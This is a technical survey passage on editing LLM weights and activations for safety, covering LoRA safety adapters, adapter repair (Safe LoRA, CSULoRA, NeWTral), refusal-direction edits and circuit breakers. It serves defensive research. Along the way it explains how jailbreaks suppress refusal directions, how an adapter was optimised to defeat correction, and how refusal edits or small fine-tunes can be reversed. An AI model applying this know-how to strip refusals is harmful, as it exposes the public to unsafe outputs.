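LoRA limits the rank of an edit, whereas sparse localisation limits the number of weights it changes. LoRA can change every weight in a chosen matrix, but the combined change must be a low-rank product BA. People use LoRA for safety either to train a new adapter that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or to repair an adapter that was trained for another purpose, such as answering legal questions, and has weakened the model's refusals.

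### Training an adapter to refuse

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Learning to do this often makes them less likely to refuse harmful requests, so developers add safety training afterwards. That training tends to make the models worse at reasoning, a loss researchers call the "safety tax". According to *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, training an adapter instead of the whole model avoids most of this loss.

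The experiments used three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. The safety data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by a single line of reasoning that ends in a decision not to answer. The researchers either updated every weight or trained an adapter, then tested the models on StrongREJECT's harmful requests and on competition maths, science and programming.

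Full fine-tuning and the LoRA adapter made the models about equally safe, but full fine-tuning lowered their reasoning scores, while the adapter kept them close to the original. The paper shows these scores only in plots. With the adapter, the 14B model did slightly worse at programming and the 8B model at competition maths, but the 7B model improved across the tasks.

The proposed explanation is that full fine-tuning changes far more than refusal requires. The researchers measured the stable rank of each weight change, which is roughly the number of directions that contribute strongly to it:

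stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂²

Stable rank is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries divided by the square of its largest singular value, which measures the matrix's strength along its strongest direction. In most layers of the 14B model, full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100. If refusal needs only a few directions, the rest of the change can disturb reasoning without adding safety. Over-refusal probably also contributes to the safety tax. According to an appendix, the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming questions, plausibly because they were trained only on refusals.

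A very small adapter was enough. In the 14B model, rank 1 did as well as higher ranks or better. Adapting only the MLP blocks worked about as well as adapting attention too. Within the MLP, adapting the up-projection alone was sufficient, but adapting the down-projection alone did noticeably worse. The up-projection reads from the residual stream, so adapting it changes what the neurons respond to but not the vectors they write. Restricting this adapter to 16 middle layers out of 48 reduced performance little, if at all, and left only about 300,000 parameters to train.

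The paper also proves a result about a simplified linear model that first learns an old task (reasoning) and then a new one (safety). If the new task needs rank s and the adapter has a rank r of at least s, then, ignoring a term that becomes negligible,

loss on the old task ≤ C × (r − s) / d

C is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and d is the stable rank of the old task's weights. If safety needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4, the bound is 3% of C when reasoning is spread over 100 dimensions, but 50% when it is spread over 6. In this model, the adapter's rank is used first for the new task, and any surplus erases the strongest directions of the old one. Full fine-tuning has no rank limit and erases the old task completely.

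The proof assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions, which may not be true in real models. The researchers found that LoRA lost its advantage on Qwen2 1.5B, an ordinary instruction-following model. They suggest that following instructions takes fewer dimensions than reasoning, so it tolerates less interference. But that model was also much smaller than the others, which could be the cause. They did not test jailbreaks, so these adapters may be easy to get around.

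### An adapter that runs beside the model

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, keep the adapter permanently separate. Theirs is a small network that reads the base model's activations but never changes them. It produces its own scores for the next token, and software mixes them with the base model's scores:

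mixed scores = λ × base scores + (1 − λ) × adapter scores

With λ = 1 the model behaves exactly as before, and with λ = 0 the adapter alone determines the output. A second adapter classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe, and the software sets λ to 1 for safe prompts and to a lower value for unsafe ones. This method is a direct alternative to weight editing, since the model's weights θ never change.

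The group built two main versions. One is a scaled-down copy of the model that runs alongside it and adds less than 1% to the computation. The other trains a LoRA on a copy of the model's last two layers and adds about 6%. The tests used Zephyr 7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. The table includes MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, and JailbreakBench, where a higher score means a safer model.

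| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT score | JailbreakBench | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 | None |
| Ordinary LoRA, always on | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 | None |
| Small side network with classifier | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 | Under 2% |
| Duplicated layers with classifier | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 | Under 8% |

The side network matched LoRA's StrongREJECT score and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Most of that advantage came from the classifier. Without it, the side network kept 91% of the MT-Bench score but reduced the StrongREJECT score by only 45%, whereas LoRA kept 90% and achieved a 93% reduction. A fairer comparison would let the same classifier switch the LoRA adapter on and off. The classifier also adds a risk, because a harmful prompt that it labels safe goes to the unprotected base model.

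### Projecting an unsafe adapter

Repairing a finished adapter is harder, because the person doing it often has no safe version to compare it with. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets its information about safety from two other checkpoints: the aligned model and the base model from before alignment. For each layer, let

V = W_aligned − W_base

The columns of V span the output directions that alignment training changed. Safe LoRA treats these as the safe directions and asks how much of the adapter's update, ΔW = BA, lies within them. The closest matrix to ΔW with all its columns in that span has the form VX, where X minimises ‖ΔW − VX‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives VᵀVX = VᵀΔW. If VᵀV is invertible, the answer is

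VX = PΔW, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

P is the projector. The cosine between a layer's update ΔW and its projection PΔW shows how far the update departs from the safe directions. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, PΔW replaces ΔW in that layer. Otherwise, the layer keeps its original update.

Suppose V has a single column, (1, 1). An update of (3, 1) projects to (2, 2), and the cosine between the update and its projection is 0.89. An update of (3, −1) projects to (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.45. At τ = 0.5, the first update stays as it is and the second is replaced by its projection, (1, 1).

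On real models, V may contain every possible direction to some degree, in which case the exact projector changes nothing. Practical versions therefore have to favour the largest directions in V. The projector also ignores sign. An update of −V would return the layer to its unaligned state, but P(−V) = −V, so the projection would leave that update unchanged. The method relies on harmful training moving the weights mostly outside the directions that alignment used, which the algebra does not guarantee.

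### Protecting the update or shrinking it

SaLoRA acts earlier, while the task adapter is being trained. It adds a fixed module, calculated from the model's activations on safety examples, that confines the update to directions in which those activations are small. It also chooses starting values for the adapter's matrices A and B to suit the task. SaLoRA is designed to prevent damage during training, so it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished adapter.

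Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, return to correcting finished adapters, and replace Safe LoRA's all-or-nothing projection with gradual shrinking. They build one projector for the layer's outputs, P_L, and another for its inputs, P_R. Each keeps the directions that account for 95% of the squared size of V. Together these split the update into four parts, depending on whether its outputs and inputs lie inside or outside the supposedly safe directions. The part inside both, P_LΔWP_R, stays unchanged. Each of the others shrinks by a factor

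γ = 1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

E is the squared size of that part. E_ref is the squared size of the unchanged part plus 5% of the total, which prevents extreme shrinking when the unchanged part is tiny. Suppose the unchanged part has a squared size of 4 and the other parts have squared sizes of 3, 1 and 12. The total is 20, so E_ref is 5, and the other parts keep 62.5%, 83% and 29% of their values. The largest part outside the safe directions shrinks most. A final step reduces the result to the adapter's original rank, so it can replace the old file directly.

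To test the methods, the group fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 examples, of which 95% taught them to follow detailed instructions and 5% were harmful requests with unsafe answers. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench and the average score on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: attacks | Llama 3.2 3B: IFEval | Gemma 3 4B: attacks | Gemma 3 4B: IFEval |
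|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| SaLoRA | 40.58% | 81.59% | 54.62% | 85.00% |
| RESTA (safety vector) | 5.19% | 66.47% | 6.54% | 63.57% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

Safe LoRA almost completely repaired Gemma but did nothing for Llama. It used the same threshold, τ = 0.5, on both, which suggests that users may need to adjust τ for each model. At 0.35, it projected so few parts of the adapter that the result barely differed from ordinary LoRA. CSULoRA avoids the threshold and worked on both models, but it lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 3.76 points. These attack rates come from direct requests and phrase matching, so they have the weaknesses of that measure.

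### Learning corrections from pairs of adapters

CSULoRA did much worse when Arazzi and colleagues tested it on adapters for eight professional fields, cutting attack success only from 54.14% to 43.63%. These adapters were trained on professional material, without the deliberately harmful examples used in CSULoRA's own test, and Arazzi and colleagues judged answers with two safety classifiers as well as phrase matching. CSULoRA's success probably depends a good deal on how the adapter's training weakened the model's refusals.

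The paper's own method, NeWTral, trains neural networks to turn the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of a safe one. The training data consists of ten adapters for each of the eight fields, each trained on a different dataset and paired with a version also trained on safety data. Separate networks handle matrices of different shapes, and each new base model needs its own set of networks.

Two kinds of network work together. A cautious one makes small changes and preserves the adapter's expertise but leaves more harmful behaviour. An aggressive one makes large changes and often removes more of it, but it turns adapters for different fields into nearly the same adapter. The average cosine between its outputs for different fields was 0.909, compared with 0.085 for adapters trained with safety data. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each matrix and chooses a weight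 g between 0 and 1:

corrected weights = (1 − g) × cautious version + g × aggressive version

The next table compares the methods in this setting. "Fidelity" measures how closely the corrected model's answers to harmless questions resemble those of the uncorrected expert. The starting points differ because some methods need an instruction-tuned model, while NeWTral's tests used base models that had never learned to refuse.

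| Method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 71.39% | 53.71% | 65.59% |
| SaLoRA | 54.14% | 54.48% | 64.95% |
| CSULoRA | 54.14% | 43.63% | 68.02% |
| NeWTral | 71.39% | 10.46% | 87.35% |
| Training with safety data from the start | 71.39% | 2.00% | 88.22% |

Across seven models of up to 72 billion parameters, NeWTral lowered the attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, while accuracy on professional questions fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Leaving a whole field out of the training pairs raised the attack success rate for corrected adapters from that field by only 0.7 to 6.7 points, as measured by one of the safety classifiers. Correction also reduced the success rate of PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, from 71.8% to 27.9%.

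The results were weaker on 14 adapters that other people had published online, where coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Harmful answers from an adapter made to give risky financial advice fell from 63% to 16%, but two of the 14 adapters did not improve. A hostile publisher can also defeat the method. Arazzi and colleagues optimised one adapter so that NeWTral's correction would turn it back into an unsafe one. After correction, it answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without this optimisation. NeWTral is therefore useful for adapters made unsafe through carelessness, but it isn't a reliable defence against malicious ones.

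### Rotating the weights before fine-tuning

Anyone who still controls the fine-tuning can protect refusals before it damages them. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that a behaviour may depend on combinations of weights, which freezing individual weights does not account for.

If a neuron has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and both its inputs equal 1 on harmful requests, its output on those requests is w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ protects this output only partly, because training can still change w₂. But the numbers a = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and b = (w₁ − w₂)/√2 describe the same neuron. Freezing a fixes the neuron's output on those requests exactly, and training can still adjust b for the new task.

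Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole matrices:

1. Run the model on harmful requests with refusals, and collect the inputs to each matrix W as the columns of H.
2. Compute HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the inputs vary along them.
3. Rewrite the matrix as W̃ = WU. This changes the coordinates and leaves the model's behaviour the same, since W = W̃Uᵀ.
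4. Score each entry of W̃ by the size of its gradient on the safety examples.
5. Freeze the top 10% and train the others on the new task.

The group fine-tuned models on maths problems. Attack success in the table is an average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning: attacks | Ordinary fine-tuning: maths | WSR-Tune: attacks | WSR-Tune: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
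| Llama 2 7B chat | 20.78% | 41.17% | 6.90% | 38.99% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 10.04% | 45.94% | 1.35% | 49.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.28% | 12.12% | 5.62% | 13.70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 3.62% | 67.32% | 2.68% | 70.81% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 5.37% | 69.75% | 4.99% | 70.81% |

The benefit was large on the Llama 2 models and small on Qwen and Gemma, where ordinary fine-tuning left few successful attacks to prevent. The rotation's own contribution is less clear. On Llama 2 7B chat, freezing high-scoring weights in the original coordinates cut attack success from 20.78% to 9.17%, with maths accuracy at 40.41%. Rotating first lowered attack success by another 2.3 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rotation mattered more on another safety-tuned version of Llama 2 7B. Freezing weights in the original coordinates left attack success at 33.95% when 10% were frozen and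 18.43% when half were, while WSR-Tune reached 14.67% by freezing 10%.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA both rely on the assumption that the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's weights reveals directions specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they found the directions in which the aligned and base models differed most. Because ordinary alignment teaches helpfulness as well as safety, they also found a second set of directions using base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

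They then fine-tuned the models on maths, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples, and split each weight update into the parts inside and outside the candidate subspace. The share inside the subspace was about the same for harmful and useful updates, and no greater than for random subspaces of the same size. If the subspace were specific to safety, that share should have differed between harmful and useful updates.

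The candidate directions influenced behaviour more than random ones, but they amplified both maths ability and harmfulness. Qwen 2.5 3B, after training on the mixture, provides a good test of Safe LoRA's central idea. Its maths accuracy was 73%, and the average harmfulness of its answers was 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update within the top half of the alignment directions reduced these to 65% and 1.69. Keeping only the part within a random subspace of the same size reduced them to 64% and 1.57, so the alignment directions had no clear advantage over random ones.

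Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the largest directions of different weight updates. In the aligned models, the updates from learning maths and from learning to give harmful answers overlapped most. If alignment and harmful training changed the same safety mechanism in opposite ways, one would expect their updates to overlap most. In a similar comparison of activations, those from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to those from maths prompts.

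The group concludes that safety isn't linearly separable in language models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. All these tests examine only the largest directions in a weight change or a set of activations, but a small direction can still control a behaviour. If a refusal direction accounted for 1% of the variation in a model's activations, it would barely affect the overlap between the largest directions, yet removing it might stop the model from refusing.

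The pruning experiments of Orgad and colleagues conflict with the broad claim. Setting selected weights to zero is itself a projection onto a linear subspace, and theirs removed much harmful behaviour with limited damage. But Orgad and colleagues chose weights by their effect on harmful answers and spared those that mattered for ordinary tasks, while Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by size and had no such filter. The pruning work also supports the idea that safety and ability are entangled, because the filter excluded most of the candidate weights in Llama and left only the separable part.

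Pruning experiments test which existing weights a harmful answer depends on, whereas adapter repair experiments test which parts of a new update damage refusals. Further training can also create new ways for the model to produce a harmful answer. Even so, the ablation by Kim and colleagues suggests that protecting selected weights during fine-tuning can work if they are chosen by their measured effects. Freezing individually scored weights more than halved attack success and reduced maths accuracy by less than one point.

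Arazzi and colleagues add evidence against using a single correction for all adapters. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they calculated the change from each unsafe adapter to its safe partner and compared these changes across fields. The average cosine was 0.028, so the correction for a medical adapter was almost no help in predicting the one for a legal adapter, while an unsafe adapter and its own safe partner had a cosine of 0.207. Low similarity between fields is not specific to safety, however, because the unsafe adapters themselves had an average cosine of only 0.034. Adding safety data raised that average to 0.085, which hints at a small shared component. They also note that a larger subspace covering several fields could still exist.

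The corrections had a more consistent effect on activations. NeWTral moved the activations for harmful prompts much further along the model's refusal direction than those for harmless ones. Many different weight changes can apparently produce the same shift in activations, which is a reason to look for safety in the activations first and then calculate the weight edit from them.

### Inspecting an adapter before merging it

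An adapter's weights can also give some warning before anyone runs it. The singular values of BA (its spectrum) show how large the update is and whether it is concentrated in one direction or spread over several. The singular vectors give those directions. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, used 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B to test whether the singular values and vectors reveal what an adapter learned.

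Ten healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had preferred. The altered adapters came from DPO with the preferences reversed, which trained the model to favour either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. A simple classifier separated healthy from altered adapters without error on 11 test cases. But it may have been distinguishing DPO from supervised fine-tuning, because none of the healthy adapters used DPO. The reversed-harmlessness and reversed-helpfulness adapters were both trained using DPO with the same settings, so comparing them avoids this problem. The classifier also separated these two groups without error, but on only five test cases.

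The direction of the update was the most useful clue, while its size mainly reflected how long training had lasted. Adapters with reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6% of harmful requests from HEx-PHI, compared with 15.3% for those with reversed helpfulness and 11.2% for healthy ones. The classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the compliance rate, mostly because it separated healthy adapters from altered ones, but it couldn't finely rank the altered adapters by harm.

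The check failed completely on adapters that Paul built from activation directions without training. A classifier trained on the DPO adapters rated every untrained adapter healthier than every DPO adapter. The untrained adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so the check may not fail in this way on working adapters built by other methods. Still, a healthy score does not prove that an adapter is safe. A hub that hosts thousands of adapters could use such a check to decide which ones to test first, but it would need healthy examples for each base model and would have to calibrate the check for each training method.

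### Merged or detachable

Merging the adapter into the model suits a developer who releases open weights, because users can leave out an adapter supplied as a separate file. But merging offers little protection against users who try to remove the refusals.

A company that hosts its own model has more reason to keep the adapter separate. It can replace the adapter when a new jailbreak appears, without retraining or redeploying the main model, and can apply the adapter only to requests that a classifier flags. The disentangled design also lets the company adjust λ for each request without extra computation. Doing this with an ordinary LoRA adapter requires running the model both with and without the adapter, which doubles the computation.

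Someone can combine a safety adapter with a task adapter by adding both products to W, but should test each combination because a safety adapter trained on the original model may not undo the damage from a particular task adapter, as the differences between professional fields suggest. It also helps to inspect and correct the task adapter before merging, and to keep its original file. Once several adapters are merged into one checkpoint, subtracting the base model recovers only their sum, so a correction designed for one adapter can no longer be applied to it alone.

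## Representation inversion: removing or reversing a direction in the activations

Representation inversion, which isn't a standard term, starts from a direction in the activations and edits the weights to remove, reverse or redirect the part of an activation that carries a harmful behaviour. The term also covers edits that strengthen a direction associated with refusal, because they use the same measurements and nearly the same algebra. Some of these edits take a single matrix multiplication, while others train the model until its harmful activations have shifted away from their original values.

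### Finding the direction

The usual estimate of v is the average activation on texts that show the behaviour minus the average on contrasting texts (a difference of means), scaled to length 1. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it from 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, at one layer and one token position.

The token position where the activations are read affects what the direction represents. In a chat model, a few formatting markers follow the user's request and open the model's turn. For the same prompts, the difference of means tracks whether the request is harmful if it is taken at the last token of the request, and whether the model is about to refuse if it is taken at the markers. In Llama 3.1 8B, these two directions are most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27.

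Jailbreaks can suppress the harmfulness direction, the refusal direction, or both. When Chua and colleagues gave the model successful "DAN" prompts, which ask it to play a character without rules, its activations still pointed along the harmfulness direction but no longer along the refusal direction. Prompts rewritten by PAIR suppressed the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both. Strengthening only one of these directions may therefore fail to stop some attacks.

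### Removing and reversing a component

Weakening, removing and reversing the component along v are the same operation at different strengths:

h' = h − a(vᵀh)v

Suppose h = (4, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along v is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Removing it (a = 1) gives (4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84), which has no component along v. Reversing it (a = 2) gives (−1.76, −4.68), whose component along v is −4.8. Removal shortens the vector from 5 to 1.4, but reversal is a reflection, so it keeps the length at 5.

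Reversal can also affect harmless text. If harmful texts have a component of about 4.8 and harmless ones about −1, reversal (a = 2) moves the harmless ones to +1, towards the harmful side. Removal gives both groups a component of zero, so later layers can't use v to tell them apart. The experiments below remove components, add to them or train the model to move them. None tests an exact reversal in the weights.

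For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the equivalent weight edit is

W' = (I − a·vvᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, I − vvᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying (4, 3) by it gives (1.12, −0.84) again.

Fully removing a direction v requires editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream and, in older models such as GPT-2, the position embeddings and the biases that blocks add. Editing only some of these can make the harmful component larger. Suppose the embedding contributes 3 to the component along v, an attention block contributes 2 and an MLP block contributes −1, for a total of 4. Editing only the MLP block removes the −1, so the total rises to 5.

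Many experiments change the activations while the model runs, and not all of these changes have an equivalent weight edit. Removing the same v after every block has one, because each removal only has to remove what the latest block added. Repeated reversal doesn't, because each reversal also flips what earlier steps have already reversed. For example, if the embedding contributes 3 along v and a block adds 2, reversing after each step gives −3, then −3 + 2 = −1, and finally 1. Editing both weight matrices to reverse their contributions gives −3 − 2 = −5, if the block otherwise behaves as before.

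The two versions also differ when the software removes a different direction at each layer, or starts halfway through the model. The stream carries earlier outputs forward without passing them through any matrix, so no edit to layer 20's weights could remove what layer 5 added. Editing layer 5 instead would also change the stream that every layer in between receives.

### ProFS: removing several directions

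Toxic language may vary along more than one direction. ProFS, the method in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), removes several at once. As Si and colleagues describe it, the method takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, computes the difference between their activations, centres these differences and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary. With those directions as the perpendicular unit columns of a matrix V, the edit is

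W' = PW, where P = I − VVᵀ

If V has one column, this is the removal formula with a = 1. The calculation needs no gradients.

ProFS still works well when some labels are wrong, which is useful because people often disagree about what is toxic. This is probably because the signs of the differences mostly don't affect singular value decomposition. Suppose three pairs each differ by 2 along the toxic direction, so the mean difference is 2. Swapping the labels of one pair changes the differences to 2, 2 and −2, and the mean falls to 0.67. Before centring, the decomposition depends on the squares, which are all 4 in both cases. The paper also presents theory and experiments suggesting that ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise filtered out.

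The main weakness of ProFS is the choice of directions. The decomposition ranks directions by the amount of variation along them, so a high-ranking one might encode the topic or grammar of a sentence as well as toxicity. According to the paper, a poor choice can drastically damage wanted abilities. ProFS also edits only some of the MLP output matrices, and the attention blocks can still write toxic components to the residual stream, so the editor has to measure whether the total toxic component has fallen.

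### Rank-One Safety Injection: strengthening refusal

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, leave the harmful component alone and try to make refusal stronger. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), computes a refusal direction s from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. It then changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W + c·s·w̄ᵀ

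Here c is the strength and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input z, the edit adds c(w̄ᵀz)s to the output, where w̄ᵀz is the average of the entries in the original output Wz.

For example, if the output is (4, 3), its average is 3.5. With c = 0.1 and s = (0.6, 0.8), the edit adds 0.1 × 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.21, 0.28). If the output is (−4, 3), the average is −0.5, so the edit pushes slightly away from refusal. ROSI is meant to give a small, consistent push towards refusal, but the push is guaranteed to go that way only when the average output is positive. Experiments are needed to show whether the combined pushes favour refusal.

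They mostly did in the models tested. The table shows, before and after the edit, the share of 550 harmful requests each model refused, the share of 512 ordinary instructions it answered, and the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary instructions answered | WildJailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
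| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |

The jailbreak results are more informative because several of these models already refused nearly all direct requests. ROSI cut the jailbreak success rate by more than half in four of the five models, but more than a third of the attacks still worked on Yi and both Qwen models. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, had the largest drop in ordinary requests answered, at 7.2 percentage points, while its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.9 points.

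MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points across the nine aligned models tested. The largest drop on any ability test was 4.4 points, for Qwen 2.5 0.5B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. All six ability tests offer a fixed set of answers, so they could miss damage to longer reasoning or conversation. The ordinary instructions came from Alpaca rather than a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, so they test over-refusal only mildly.

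Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried ROSI on the Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. These models refuse so little that comparing harmful and harmless requests doesn't give a useful direction. The group therefore added a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests, measured the direction, made the edit and removed the prompt. Refusals rose from 50.0% to 86.0% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen version and from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. When the group measured the direction without the system prompt, the edit lowered refusals in the Qwen version from 50.0% to 33.6%.

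The edit restored the Llama model's refusal of direct requests but gave it little protection against DAN jailbreaks. The edited model refused all 550 direct requests, but the jailbreaks still succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 90.3% before the edit. Testing only direct requests would have missed this weakness.

The algebra works in both directions, so an edit of this kind can also weaken a model's refusals.

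### Circuit breakers and RMU: training harmful activations away

Closed-form edits assume that someone can write the harmful direction down. Two methods from 2024 train the model to move its harmful activations without identifying a shared harmful direction first. RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, aims to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, give its loss on harmful text as

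‖h_new − c·r‖

where h_new is the activation of the model in training, r is a random vector that stays fixed, and c is a large number. Training therefore drives every harmful activation towards the same meaningless point. Later layers receive something they can't use, and the model writes badly on the dangerous subject. Zou and colleagues found that c takes a lot of tuning.

Their own method, circuit breakers, needs no random target. It compares the new activation with the one that a frozen copy of the original model computes for the same text:

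rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

Suppose h_old is (4, 3). If training has not changed the activation, the cosine and the loss are both 1. If h_new is (−3, 4), which is perpendicular to h_old, the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 for (−4, −3), the exact opposite of h_old, because the formula counts every negative cosine as zero. This loss therefore stops moving the activation once it is perpendicular to its old value.

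Rerouting requires a much larger change than removing one direction. Projection removes only the component along a shared direction v, whereas the rerouting loss is lowest when nothing remains along the entire old activation, including whatever it carried about topic and grammar. The intended result of rerouting is a refusal or incoherent text.

A retain loss protects the model's other behaviour by penalising the distance between old and new activations on harmless text, ‖h_old − h_new‖. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss, then shifts steadily until both losses count equally at the last step. Only LoRA adapters are trained, and merging them into the model's weights gives an ordinary edited checkpoint.

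If a harmful training example includes the request, a well-aligned model's activations may reflect an impending refusal, and training would reroute those activations as well. Zou and colleagues therefore often delete the request and keep only the harmful answer. For Llama 3, they also add refusals to the retain set. That set also includes XSTest, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence that their models don't over-refuse.

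For Llama 3 8B, average compliance over direct requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and compliance under prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Its conversation score on MT-Bench barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. Mistral 7B's average compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53. A version of Mistral trained to resist attacks complied 31.7% of the time and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench.

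Later tests were less favourable. Chua and colleagues tested circuit breakers against four jailbreaks, including PAIR and CodeAttack. The average success rate fell from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen 2.5 7B. CodeAttack's success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 27.7%. The method did little harm elsewhere. Over-refusal on the CoCoNot benchmark fell slightly in both models, and average ability scores changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

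These results come from researchers with a rival method, who may not have tuned circuit breakers for Qwen as carefully as their own. HARC trains a LoRA adapter so that harmful text activates both the harmfulness and refusal directions, at the end of the prompt and during the answer. It reached 9.2% on Llama and 13.3% on Qwen, with less over-refusal on XSTest than the original models. But CodeAttack still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama and 34.0% on Qwen, because CodeAttack prompts hardly activate either direction, which leaves the training little to strengthen. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC. Chua and colleagues suspect that HARC is easier to undo than broader methods because its effect on the activations is narrow.

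### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization (REPO) aims to make toxic and harmless text indistinguishable inside the model. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) start with prompts that each have a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They attach a small neural network, the discriminator, to the model's last layer to estimate, for each token, the probability that the activation came from the toxic text.

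Two kinds of training run at once. The discriminator learns to make better estimates, while the language model learns to make them worse:

language model's loss = w × retain loss − (1 − w) × discriminator's loss

The minus sign means that the language model's loss falls as the discriminator's loss rises. If the discriminator gives a toxic token a 0.9 probability of being toxic, its loss on that token is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If the activations contain no information about toxicity, the best it can do is give every token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The retain loss measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on non-toxic text, and w sets the balance between the two losses.

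The last layer is a sensible place for this because the next-token scores are a linear function of its activations. If toxic and harmless continuations gave identical activations there, the model would predict the same next token after either. Training only makes the activations approximately identical, and even if one discriminator can't tell them apart, a more powerful one might.

One comparison suggests that toxicity isn't confined to a single direction. REPO reduced the toxicity score of GPT-2 Small from 0.512 to 0.240 with a linear discriminator, which can use only one direction at a time, though that direction can change during training. With a two-layer discriminator, which can also detect patterns that no single direction captures, REPO reduced the score to 0.191. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed in either case.

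The group also adapted RMU and circuit breakers to toxicity, and compared all three methods with DPO and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which focuses on making unwanted text less likely. The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, right after each edit and again after further fine-tuning on ten toxic examples.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium: after edit | GPT-2 Medium: after fine-tuning | Gemma 2B: after edit | Gemma 2B: after fine-tuning |
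|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | Not given | 0.486 | Not given |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

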